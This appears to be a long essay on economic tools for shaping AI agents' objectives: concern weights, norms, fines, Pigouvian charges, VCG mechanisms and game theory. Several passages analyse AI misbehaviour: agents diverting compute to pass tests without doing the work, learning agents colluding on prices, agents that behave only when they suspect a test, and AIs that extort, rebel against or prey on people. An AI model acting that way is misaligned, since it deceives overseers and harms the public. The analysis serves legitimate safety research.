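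One of those conditions is "mutual unconcern", which means that traders don't care about the interests of the people they trade with. An agent with positive weights on its customers violates this condition. If the weight is 1, the agent is indifferent between charging $10 and $1 for a delivery, because every dollar the owner loses is a dollar the customer gains. If the weight is above 1, it would rather deliver for free than charge. A designer who accepts Gauthier's argument would therefore remove the weights on trading partners in competitive markets and keep those on bystanders.

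It is hard to say exactly where the morally free zone ends. Mullins (2017) argues in *Gauthier, Equilibrium, and the Emergence of Morality* that Gauthier relied on two inconsistent principles for deciding when morality arises, which he assumed were equivalent.

Real markets are never perfect, and Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, thinks that Gauthier overstated his case. Competition excuses people from some ordinary norms but not all. Heath compares firms to athletes. A runner who trains harder or takes steroids makes things worse for the other runners, who have to train harder to keep up. Society encourages such contests because outsiders benefit from them, and a contest is healthy if these benefits exceed what the competitors lose. Training usually passes this test, while steroids damage the athletes' health.

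In business, the outsiders are customers, who get lower prices, and everyone else who uses prices as information. Heath's general position, known as the market failures approach, is that a firm may beat its rivals on price and quality but should not profit from market failures, such as unpriced pollution or customers' ignorance. He also expects more restraint inside a firm than between firms, because competition does not protect employees from their managers in the same way. A delivery agent could therefore undercut a rival courier but should not treat its own dispatcher as an opponent.

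### Harm that reaches people through prices

Suppose a rival courier delivers 50 parcels a day, charging $10 for each and spending $7.60 to deliver it. The agent spends only $7 per delivery. It charges $9 and wins all 50 customers.

| Who is affected | What changes | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Earns $2 on each of 50 parcels | +$100 |
| Customers | Save $1 on each parcel | +$50 |
| Rival | Loses a profit of $2.40 on each parcel | −$120 |
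| Total | | +$30 |

Society saves a total of $30 in fuel and labour, at 60 cents a parcel. The rest is money moving from one person to another.

An objective that counts harm to others but not benefits to them scores this plan at 100 − 120 = −20, so the agent refuses to compete. It would refuse many other improvements too, because almost any better product takes customers from someone. Lowering the weight on others to 0.8 would make the plan acceptable but also make the agent more tolerant of noise and pollution. Including the customers' savings raises the score to +30, so the agent accepts the plan. The plan also passes Heath's test, because the two competitors together lose $20 and the customers gain $50.

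Economists usually leave price-mediated effects out of such calculations because the gains and losses cancel. But ignoring the rival's loss while still counting the owner's profit is risky. Suppose the agent's deliveries cost $8 each, more than the rival's, and it wins the customers at the old price of $10 by falsely promising faster service. The owner again earns $100 and the rival again loses $120, but the customers gain nothing. The total is −$20, because each parcel now costs 40 cents more to deliver. An agent that ignores the rival's loss would still make the false promise, because it counts only the $100 gain.

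A full count would prevent this, but the agent would have to know the rival's costs, which the rival has good reason to keep secret. A norm against false advertising leads to the same decision without that information. This is a strong practical argument for a division of labour in which the agent ignores losses that honest competition causes through prices, provided it follows norms against deception and collusion.

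Price-mediated effects cancel only if a dollar counts the same for everyone. If the rival is poor and has a distributional weight of 2, the honest plan scores 100 + 50 − 240 = −90. If the rival's drivers spend months looking for work, society also loses what they would have produced, so the loss is more than a transfer. In 1986, the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that price-mediated effects can also reduce efficiency when markets are incomplete or people lack information.

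Norms can cause market failures as well as repair them. Heath mentions the film *Chariots of Fire*, in which British student runners share a norm against training too hard. The most talented runner wins whether everybody trains or nobody does, so the norm suits the runners, but spectators see slower races. Couriers might treat undercutting each other's prices as bad manners. If the agent learned this norm from its rivals and gave it a penalty above $30, it would reject the honest plan, and customers would keep paying $10. The norm term should exclude rules that mainly protect competitors from competition.

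### Counting the same harm twice

Noise at night involves both a valuation and a norm. Residents of the poorer street would together pay $60 for quiet. At a weight of 1, the loud route there scores 40, so a quiet-hours norm changes the agent's choice only if its penalty exceeds $40.

The norm exists mainly because noise wakes people up, and the residents' valuations already include that, so the penalty should not be very large. It should cover only what the $60 leaves out, such as the effect of poverty, which a designer could also correct with a distributional weight.

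| What the agent subtracts | Score of the loud route | Earnings needed to justify the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Valuations at a weight of 1 | 40 | $60 |
| Valuations at a weight of 1 and a $60 penalty | −20 | $120 |
| Valuations at a weight of 2 | −20 | $120 |
| Valuations at a weight of 2 and a $60 penalty | −80 | $180 |

If the penalty and the higher weight both correct for poverty, the agent needs only one of them. An agent that uses both would refuse a delivery worth $150, although the noise does only $120 of harm by the designer's standard.

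The valuations may omit some of what a norm protects. Residents plan their evenings around quiet hours, and other couriers may observe those hours only as long as most couriers do. A penalty for these effects does not count anything twice. But an agent that learns norms from sanctions can't easily separate these effects from the harms the valuations already include, because a resident who shouts at a courier does not explain how much of the anger is about lost sleep and how much is about the broken rule.

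A simpler solution is to use only one term for each kind of harm. The designer could drop the residents' valuations of noise and set the same $150 penalty on every street. The loud route would then score −50 on both the poorer and the richer street. One advantage of norms over prices is that norms can protect people equally, whatever they can afford.

The way a norm term varies with behaviour also matters. Kato and colleagues used Heath's sum of utility and appropriateness to simulate resource sharing under norms that resembled fixed, proportional and progressive taxes. Only the progressive norm avoided increasing inequality, and it also made productive use of the resource. The simulation suggests that a designer should consider more than the average size of a penalty, but it does not show that real people would develop or follow such a norm.

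### Are norms a kind of market?

According to *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026), the economist Steven Cheung rejected the boundary between markets and norms and thought that all human exchanges are transactions of some kind. In his view, people use prices when they are easy to agree on, and rely on customs and courtesy when they are not. In his example, a child who smiles and gets a piece of candy has taken part in a transaction, although nobody named a price.

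Chai applies this idea inside an AI system. Five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, would compete for computing resources, and a module that damaged the work of others would lose some of its share. Suppose the system makes up a plausible answer because doing so takes little computation. If the answer contradicts facts stored in the knowledge module, the modules responsible incur a penalty, and the rules module adds another. Over time, the penalties for making things up would outweigh the computation saved. Chai thinks the system would need less correction from outside because ethics would be built into these penalties.

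Chai describes this mechanism but does not test it, and concedes that it cannot determine which ethical constraints to encode. The modules might also settle on bland answers that cause no problems for any of them. The people the system affects are not modules, so if a false answer hurts a customer but contradicts nothing in the system's records, no module pays for it. That harm is an externality of the internal market, and the designer still needs a term in the objective for harm to the customer.

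Cheung's view is also hard to test, because if every exchange counts as a market, no observation could show that a norm is something else. A more specific version would be that a norm puts an implicit price on bad behaviour, in the form of guilt and disapproval. If so, adding a fine should raise the total price and reduce bad behaviour.

### The day-care study

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested the effect of a fine at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, the economists introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least 10 minutes late had to pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child with their next monthly bill. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve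 weeks later, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness about doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered several explanations. One is that the contract did not mention lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually expel their child, then inferred from the fine that nothing so bad would happen. Another is that parents may have seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. They may have kept seeing it that way after the price fell to zero. The data were not enough to determine which explanation was right.

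The fine may have replaced the guilt instead of adding to it, which would have lowered the total penalty for being late. A defender of Cheung could give this explanation, but unless someone measures the guilt separately, the theory can fit any result.

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted the data. In remarks quoted by Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the experiment with ten centres whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls, and this time they recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the fine and rose further after it ended, and the increase was larger among families that had often been late before.

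A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups in Asnières-sur-Seine fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the town introduced a penalty in 2013. Parents had helped design it, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. It increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Because the penalty applied at all 32 centres, there was no comparison group. Lateness was also rare to begin with, at about 0.6% of pick-ups compared with roughly 5% in Haifa.

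Laboratory experiments suggest that a fine affects different people in opposite ways. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid participants in advance for a task. Those who did not do it kept the money but left their partner with extra work. A fine paid to the partner had no effect on average, because it made selfish participants more reliable and considerate ones less so. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, the considerate participants became more reliable. The effect therefore depended on who received the money as well as on the amount, which is difficult to explain if a norm is only an implicit price.

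In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let participants take money from a stranger and charged some of them a fixed penalty for doing so. The penalty stopped some people from taking anything, but those who still took money took more. Participants thought taking a large amount was more acceptable when there was a penalty. A fee paid before taking money reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size charged afterwards had no significant effect.

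These results show that a small fine can backfire, but not that it usually does. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

### What a fine does to an artificial agent

For an agent that maximises a fixed objective, a norm penalty works like a price from the start. The agent has no guilt for the penalty to displace, so raising the penalty weight λ never makes it break the norm more often. Unless the designer uses a side constraint, the agent will still break the norm when the gain exceeds the penalty, just as parents paid daycare fines for extra time.

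An agent that judges norms by their expected punishment could react to new information as the parents did. Suppose the delivery agent can save $100 by taking the loud route, but thinks there is a 10% chance that residents will get its owner banned from the street, which would cost the owner $2,000. The expected loss is $200, so the agent avoids the noise. If the residents then announce a $50 fine and the agent concludes that this is the worst they will do, it takes the loud route and comes out $50 ahead. An agent whose objective penalises the breach itself has no such reason to change its behaviour.

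Teixeira's participants responded to a fixed penalty by taking more, and an agent may have a similar incentive even if its attitude to the norm doesn't change. If N is 1 for any night with a noisy delivery, a second noisy delivery that night adds nothing to the penalty. N should therefore increase with the number of deliveries and their loudness.

The agent's payments could also change how people see the norm. According to *Kenneth Arrow, moral obligations, and public policies*, Arrow thought that public policy and norms affect each other. If the agent pays residents for every noisy night, other couriers may start treating quiet as something they can buy, and the day-care results suggest that ending the payments might not restore the norm. This conflicts with the economic case for compensation, since paying the residents $80 would leave both them and the owner better off than a quiet night.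 Kornhauser and colleagues found that it was payments to the injured party that made considerate people less reliable. Paying the city instead might be safer for the norm, but the residents would lose sleep without being compensated.

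## Charging an agent for harm instead of giving it concern for others

A delivery agent that cares only about its owner's money will still take the quiet route if noise costs the owner enough. A designer can therefore leave the objective as G alone, without weights or norm penalties, and rely on someone outside to charge for the harm. The agent then treats other people's losses as an expense, like fuel. Economists have long dealt with externalities this way, and the approach is attractive for AI because nobody has to look inside the agent to find out what it values.

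### Pigou's charge

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm. The loud route does $150 of harm, so the city charges $150 for using it. The route is then worth $100 − $150 = −$50 to the owner. If a delivery earned $200, the agent would pay the charge and make the noise. This is efficient because the owner gains more than the residents lose. When the harm depends on how much someone pollutes, the charge per unit should equal the harm from one more unit.

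Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the authority needs enough information to price the harm fairly accurately and enough power to collect the money. (Kee Siong Ng is a computer scientist, not the economist Ng who defended wealth maximisation.) If the city prices the $150 harm at only $80, the agent takes the loud route and its owner keeps $20 of the $100 gain. If the city catches only one noisy delivery in ten, it has to charge $1,500 for each one it catches to make the expected charge $150, and an agent with $500 in its account can't pay that.

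### Coase's bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase objected to treating one side as the sole cause of a harm. In one example, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the two harms must be compared to see which is greater. If it is clear who has the right to decide and bargaining costs nothing, the two will reach an efficient deal without anyone calculating a tax. The owner and the residents did this in the earlier example of a market for quiet.

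Bargaining is harder with thirty residents. Suppose the owner has the right to make noise and asks for $105 to stay away. If the residents split this equally, each pays $3.50 for quiet worth $5. But a resident who pays nothing sleeps just as well, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If the residents have the right to quiet and the delivery is worth $200, the owner could pay each of them $5 and have $50 left. But any one resident could refuse to agree unless they got most of the $50.

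A cap-and-trade system makes the right to do harm easier to trade. An authority caps the total harm, issues permits for it and lets people buy and sell them. The permits should end up with whoever gains most from each unit of harm. The authority no longer has to know the right price, but it still has to choose the cap.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

Another way to find the price is to ask people for their valuations under rules that give them no reason to lie. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, asks each participant what every option is worth to them. It selects the option a* with the highest total, and participant i pays

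pᵢ = max Σ vⱼ(b) − Σ vⱼ(a*)

Both sums cover everyone except i, and the maximum is over all options b. The first term is the most the others could have had if i had not taken part, and the second is what they actually get. The difference is the harm that i's participation does to them.

Suppose three people value a parking space at $10, $7 and $4, and each bids that amount. In Vickrey's second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays $7, because without her the space would have gone to someone who values it at $7. The losers pay nothing. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she bid $6, she would miss a space worth $10 to her that she could have had for $7. If the person who values the space at $7 bid $11, he would win but pay $10, which is $3 more than it is worth to him.

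In general, participant i ends up with vᵢ(a*) − pᵢ, which equals everyone's total value from a* minus a term that i's report cannot change. The mechanism maximises the reported total, so i does best by reporting honestly so that it maximises the true total.

Suppose the night's delivery is worth $200. The loud route has a total value of $200 − $150 = $50, so the mechanism selects it. Without the owner, the residents would have had a quiet night, so the owner pays the $150 that the noise costs them. This payment equals Pigou's charge, but the city does not have to estimate anything to set it.

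A resident who claimed a loss of $1,000 would change the decision to the quiet route, but would have to pay $55, the amount everyone else together would lose. Nobody would pay that to avoid $5 of noise. But the mechanism doesn't protect against groups of liars. If two residents both claimed to lose $1,000, neither would pay anything, because either claim alone would be enough to keep the street quiet.

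The residents also receive none of the owner's $150. If their compensation increased with the losses they reported, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Learning agents that submit valuations

Ng and his co-authors applied the mechanism to agents that learn as they go and may plan over different lengths of time. At each step, every agent submits a number for each possible combination of the agents' actions. The mechanism selects the combination with the highest total and charges each agent according to the formula. An agent's utility for the step is its reward minus its payment.

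An agent that plans ahead has to decide whether to subtract the payments it expects to make from the value it reports. In one example, two agents want to enter a tunnel that leads to a treasure and has room for only one of them. The first values the treasure at 100 and the second at 90. If both report these values, the first agent goes in and pays 90. But if the first agent anticipates this payment and reports only its expected profit of 10, while the second still reports 90, the mechanism sends in the second agent, which values the treasure less.

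Ng and colleagues therefore have every agent report the rewards it expects from now on minus the payments it expects at later steps. In another example, a factory makes one perishable item per step and has material for two. Three agents value an item at 100, 80 and 60, and the third arrives a step late. The first two agents get the items in either order. Each pays 60, what the third agent would have gained from an item.

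With these valuations, honest reporting is best for each agent as long as all the others are honest too, whereas in a single second-price auction it is best whatever the others do. The proof also assumes that the agents know exactly how their environment works. In practice, each agent would have to learn one model of the environment and another of the payments, which depend on what the other agents want and how they behave.

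### Paperclips and the level playing field

Ng and colleagues think a mechanism of this kind could stop Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. They expect each additional batch of paperclips to bring the maximiser less reward, while the other agents become increasingly eager to prevent the next one. At some point, stopping is worth more to the others than continuing is to the maximiser, and the mechanism halts production.

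The argument assumes that agents are roughly equal. Ng and colleagues concede that it fails if one superintelligent agent's welfare dominates everyone else's, which could happen gradually if the rich keep getting richer. The assumption that each additional gain brings a smaller reward is also doubtful, because Bostrom's machine values the billionth paperclip as much as the first. If it values paperclips highly enough, the mechanism will approve every factory it proposes.

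The machine would also have to accept the mechanism's decisions. Ng and colleagues see no way to enforce them on powerful agents "in the wild", outside platforms built for the purpose. The proposal is realistic on a platform that controls what every agent can do and holds the agents' money.

### Two refineries

The worked example has two oil refineries that can each produce up to 100 million litres of fuel a day at a profit of 20 cents a litre. One emits twice as much greenhouse gas as the other for the same output, and each ton emitted does $190 of harm.

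With no charge, both refineries run at full capacity and together emit 302,664 tons a day. The dirtier one earns $20 million a day while doing about $38 million of harm. With a charge of $190 a ton, the cleaner refinery cuts its output to about 63 million litres and the dirtier one to about 51 million. Ng and colleagues report emissions of 28,682 tons under the charge, although the figure is about 28,040 if the outputs aren't rounded. Either way, the charge cuts emissions by more than 90% but fuel production by only about 43%.

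Ng and colleagues then replaced the charge with a cap. Each day, an authority sold permits for 15,000 tons in five lots of 3,000, each through a second-price auction. At first, each refinery bid what a lot would add to its profit. The cleaner refinery won the first lot for $6.1 million. It then had most of what it needed, so it bid only $1.6 million for the next lot, which the dirtier refinery won at that price. At the end of the day, the cleaner refinery had made $3.1 million and the dirtier one $5.3 million. The cleaner refinery would have made more by letting its rival win the first lot. Second-price auctions may therefore not reward honest bidding when they are held in a series, even though a single one does.

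Next, learning agents placed the bids. They saw only how many permits each side held and learned by trial and error which bids worked well.

| What the bidders tried to increase | Average price of a one-ton permit |
|---|---|
| Profit from each lot separately, without learning | about $750 |
| Their own profit over the day | about $100 |
| The two refineries' shared profit | $0 |
| Their own profit, minus any profit of the rival's | about $550 |

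The agents that shared profits learned, without communicating, to pay nothing for their permits, and together they earned $19.49 million a day. In the weighted sum, each gave the other's profit a weight of 1 and the public a weight of 0. They cooperated at the expense of whoever would have received the permit money, much as language models sometimes do when they fix prices.

The collusion did not increase pollution, because the cap still limited emissions to 15,000 tons. But the price no longer reflected how much the refineries needed the permits. A regulator who took $0 to mean that they hardly needed them might tighten the cap far too much. With the fixed charge of $190, the refineries could not have changed the price, but the regulator would have had to know the harm in advance.

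### Market prices as a restraint

Some restraint may come from ordinary markets, without any special charge. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use the capacity for productive work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without writing the software the firm wanted. With A for the total capacity and b for the diverted part, the agent maximises

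m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of profit that the agent expects the firm to keep, and f is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which rises more and more slowly as b increases.

If many agents start to divert capacity, human software engineers have less AI help and produce less, so firms want fewer of them and wages fall. Because labour is then cheaper, each remaining unit of useful computing adds more to profit. Diverting another unit therefore means giving up more profit than before. This discourages the agents from diverting more, but only partly, and output still falls.

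It also works only because the agent cares about its firm's profit. If the agent cared only about its test score, wages would make no difference to it.

The restraint weakens if diversion can hurt everyone at once, for example when an agent's unauthorised actions spread to other firms' systems. In Pinter's model, a common loss becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. The loss destroys part of every firm's income but doesn't affect the agents' test scores. Profit matters less to agents that expect a loss, so they divert more, which makes the loss even more likely.

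The same economy can then settle in very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, a common loss destroys 99% of output. If agents expect little diversion, they divert about 3% of capacity, and the chance of a loss is roughly 14%. If they expect a lot, they divert about 87%, and a loss is almost certain. There is also an equilibrium at about 35%, but a small change in expectations would push the economy away from it.

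A Pigouvian charge is hard to design in this model. A firm's owner cannot enforce how the agent uses its capacity, so Pinter considers a charge on installing capacity rather than on diverting it. With one industry, firms install too much because each ignores how its investment affects wages and the common risk. A small coordinated cut in installation then makes people better off, provided the feedback from risk is not too strong.

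With two industries, the same charge can reduce welfare. In Pinter's example, agents in one industry divert about 61% of their capacity, while those in the other divert only 0.25%. A small charge on the first industry raises welfare, but a charge on the second lowers it. The second industry then produces less, which makes the first industry's product less scarce and lowers its price. Useful work in the first industry then pays less, so its agents divert more.

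Checking the agents' work more closely isn't always an improvement. If all firms do it, useful production and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable again. But in the one-industry model, moving a little money from new capacity to checking raises welfare.

Directing the agents of many firms can make diversion either more or less attractive to a large AI provider. The provider knows that diversion lowers the wages all those firms pay, but also that it puts all of them at risk.

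To get a rough sense of scale, Pinter asked four language models for plausible numbers, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents would divert 1.0 to 6.6% of capacity, that the yearly chance of a common loss would be 0.1 to 1.3%, and that there would be only one equilibrium. Of the 36 alternative scenarios they proposed, one implied a loss probability of about 68% and another about 83%. These figures rest on guesses by AI systems, and nobody has yet estimated the model from data on real agents.

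### Would a selfish AI obey the law?

Pinter's agents have a stake in their firms' success, but some people expect law and trade to restrain even an AI that wants nothing humans want. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people. He thinks this would work even for a paperclip maximiser, as long as it was about as capable as a human. If the law let it own property, it could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. Theft or violence could get it shut down, which would stop it from making any more.

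The argument doesn't depend on AIs caring about others or on accurate valuations. Its supporters add that AIs will want stable laws for their own protection. Today's AIs will one day be obsolete, so they have a reason to oppose a precedent of robbing the weak.

Critics reply that a paperclip maximiser would want the freedom to commit profitable crimes as well as to own property. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus, with a 40% chance of getting caught and losing everything. Its expected wealth is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times what it has now, so it releases the virus. AIs don't get sick, and quite a few of them might profit from the upheaval.

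Supporters of legal freedoms also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that because war is wasteful, rational opponents should always have some deal that both prefer to fighting. Critics answer that the deal may be extortion. An AI that can credibly threaten a pandemic could demand half of everyone's wealth, and people would be better off paying than refusing. It could then demand more the next day. As AIs grow stronger and need people less, people have reason to accept worse deals.

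The two sides also disagree about why people obey the law. The critics argue that most people never seriously consider murder or fraud, because they want to do what those around them think is right. Police officers and judges mostly want this too, so the law can rely on them. If nearly everyone were purely selfish, including the people who guard the weapons and the money, the law might collapse.

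Supporters think this gets the order wrong, because people came to value honesty and property rights after these had proved useful. When cheating helps people get ahead, it spreads, as it did among students who got ChatGPT to write their essays. Schools then have to change the rules so that honesty is the better strategy again. Supporters expect AIs in a similar position to learn similar habits. They also argue that AIs will have less reason to harm people as people become less important, just as few of us have reason to attack hunter-gatherers.

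The critics have the stronger case where AIs can escape punishment. Hunter-gatherers lost most of their land to people who had nothing against them but wanted to farm it. Barnett's argument is much stronger where a violation would probably fail, as in most current uses of AI.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

Whether a selfish AI has enough to gain from obeying the law depends partly on its attitude to risk. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) consider an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make it cooperate.

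Now suppose that the AI's utility from wealth w, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This can never exceed 1, so taking over the universe is worth at most 1, and a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

An offer of $394 is enough. Spread over time, with future payments discounted at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day.

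Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to be moderately risk-averse. An extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger payment that might not come. The plan also requires the AI to consider payment more likely than a successful rebellion. An AI that was almost sure to win would rebel, so they hope to pay weaker AIs for help before such a strong one exists.

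In a forum discussion of *Risk Averse AIs*, one commenter doubted that anything like current training methods could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse. One of the two proposers replied that he was also unsure, but thought the chances were good enough to try.

### Predation and trade with a superintelligence

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips and which gives human welfare a weight of zero. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it or steal it. If people can punish theft and lose less by doing so than by tolerating it, they will punish it, and the AI will buy the zinc. The threat of punishment won't deter the AI if it is too strong to punish.

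Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time. First, they can no longer punish the AI, but they can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. Let S be what the AI gains by stealing everything once, T what it gains in each period by taking only a moderate share, and s what it gets in each later period if people have left. It takes the moderate share if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the AI's discount factor, which is closer to 1 the more patient it is. With an S of 100, a T of 40 and an s of 10, it holds back if δ is at least 2/3.

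Even if people have nowhere to go, the same condition applies, because people who have lost everything have no reason to keep producing. A patient AI would tax them like a dictator who wants the country to stay productive. Thompson accepts that this could amount to slavery, although the owner would have a selfish reason to keep its slaves healthy.

Finally, suppose the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI is patient enough, it pays for zinc before people produce it. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence level. The worst outcome in the model therefore requires an impatient AI that people can't punish or escape. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

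All these restraints depend on the AI needing something that people produce. Thompson argues that it would still gain by leaving simple work to people and saving its own computing power for harder problems. But people also use land, energy and materials. If machines could produce more zinc with the same resources, a patient AI would have good reason to replace people, and its patience would then make things worse for people.

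Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. People might pay it to stop, as in Coase's bargain, but they can't if it has no use for anything they own.

### Removing the charge

A selfish agent that pays for its harm may behave exactly like one that cares. Suppose the city charges $150 for the loud route and spends the money on its people, to whom the agent gives the same weight w as to the residents. The loud route then scores

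100 − 150 + w(150 − 150) = −50

whatever the weight is. With the right charge in place, every version of the agent takes the quiet route, and watching it tells us nothing about whether it is conscientious. The difference appears only when the city drops the charge.

| Agent | Loud route with the $150 charge | Loud route without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0 on others | −50 | 100 |
| Weight of 0.5 | −50 | 25 |
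| Weight of 1 | −50 | −50 |
| Weight of 0, with a norm penalty of 250 | −300 | −150 |

The selfish agent switches to the loud route, and so does the agent with a weight of 0.5, because its weight is below the threshold of 2/3. The agent with a weight of 1 stays on the quiet route because of the residents' losses, and the agent with the norm penalty stays because the noise would still break the norm.

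The agent also has to believe that the charge is gone for good. Even a selfish agent may keep to the quiet route if it suspects a test or expects the city to punish it later.

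## What concern for others does to strategic behaviour

The residents on the delivery route can only put up with the noise or escape it. Rival couriers, suppliers and other AI systems respond to what the agent does, and they may behave differently once they know it cares about them. Giving weight to others' interests can therefore protect bystanders but do harm when the agent and the other parties react to each other.

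### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

Now suppose a player adds the other's payoff to its own at a weight of w.

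| Player's choice | Score if the other cooperates | Score if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

Cooperating scores higher than defecting against a cooperator if w is above 2/3, and against a defector if w is above 1/4. A player with a weight above 2/3 therefore always cooperates, and one with a weight below 1/4 always defects.

Between these thresholds, the player cooperates only with a defector. At a weight of 1/2, cooperating with a defector scores 2.5 and defecting scores 1.5, but against a cooperator, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 4.5. When two such players meet, each wants to do the opposite of the other. If neither can predict the other and both randomise, each cooperates two thirds of the time, and both defect in one round out of nine.

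Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, show how the thresholds depend on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 4 instead of 3 and mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1, the thresholds swap places. A player who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff then cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs can't predict how an agent with a moderate weight will behave.

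### Agents with the same goal

Even full concern for others does not guarantee the best result. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the world gains 10 units of value. If neither pushes, it gains 6, and if only one does, it gains nothing. Both want only the highest total. But if each expects the other not to push, each does best by not pushing, and they end up with 6. This is a Nash equilibrium, which means neither can improve the result by changing only their own choice.

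Regan's solution was a procedure in which each person finds out who else is willing to cooperate, then does their part in the best plan that those willing can carry out together. A larger weight on others' welfare would not help, since Whiff and Poof already care only about the total.

Alger and Weibull prove a similar result for larger groups. Suppose ten robots each use either an old radio channel or a new one. Each robot gains 2 for every other robot on its channel if it uses the old one, or 3 if it uses the new one. If all ten use the old channel and one switches alone, it loses 18 and each of the others loses 2. A selfish robot counts a loss of 18, while one that gives the others' payoffs a weight of 1 counts 36, so concern for others strengthens its reason not to switch first. A robot that also takes into account what would happen if everyone acted as it does may switch.

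Concern for others can even create a coordination problem where selfish agents have none, according to *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006). Suppose two robots get 2 each on the old channel and 3 each on the new one, and a robot that switches alone gets 2.5 and leaves the other with 0.5. Selfish robots both switch. A robot that gives the other's payoff a weight above 1/3 won't switch first, because it would gain 0.5 while the other lost 1.5. Two such robots can stay on the old channel indefinitely.

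In other games, concern makes the better outcome easier to reach. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, for 4 each, while either can catch a hare alone, for 3. A selfish hunter goes after the stag only if the other is at least 75% likely to come. A hunter who puts a weight of 1 on the other's payoff needs a likelihood of only 37.5%, because choosing the hare might leave a willing partner with nothing. Hunting hares is still an equilibrium, but a less likely one.

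### Altruistic cars among selfish drivers

Traffic is a well-studied case of partial concern. A selfish driver minimises their own travel time, while an altruistic one also counts the delay they cause other drivers. If every driver is altruistic, total travel time can reach its minimum. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) shows that a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers can have a higher total travel time than selfish drivers alone.

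His example has three roads. Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 self-driving cars use them.

| Road | Travel time | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | Everyone |
| B | 1 minute for every 100 cars | Everyone |
| C | 10 minutes | Human drivers only |

If the self-driving cars are selfish, they fill road B, the people take road C, and everyone arrives in 10 minutes. An altruistic car on road B also counts the extra hundredth of a minute it adds for each of about 1,000 cars, which brings its total to 20 minutes, the same as road A. The altruistic cars are therefore willing to move to A. If they do, the people move from C to B until B takes 10 minutes again. The people gain nothing, and the average trip rises to 15 minutes. The tie isn't essential, because if road A took 19 minutes, the altruistic cars would strictly prefer it and the average would be 14.5.

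When travel times rise linearly with traffic, mixing altruistic and selfish traffic can increase total delay by up to 50% in networks made by joining roads end to end or side by side. By comparison, purely selfish traffic takes at most a third longer than the optimum. The potential harm from mixing is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and disappears as that share approaches zero or 100%. It is larger when travel times rise more steeply. If they depend on the fourth power of traffic, a mixture can triple the total delay.

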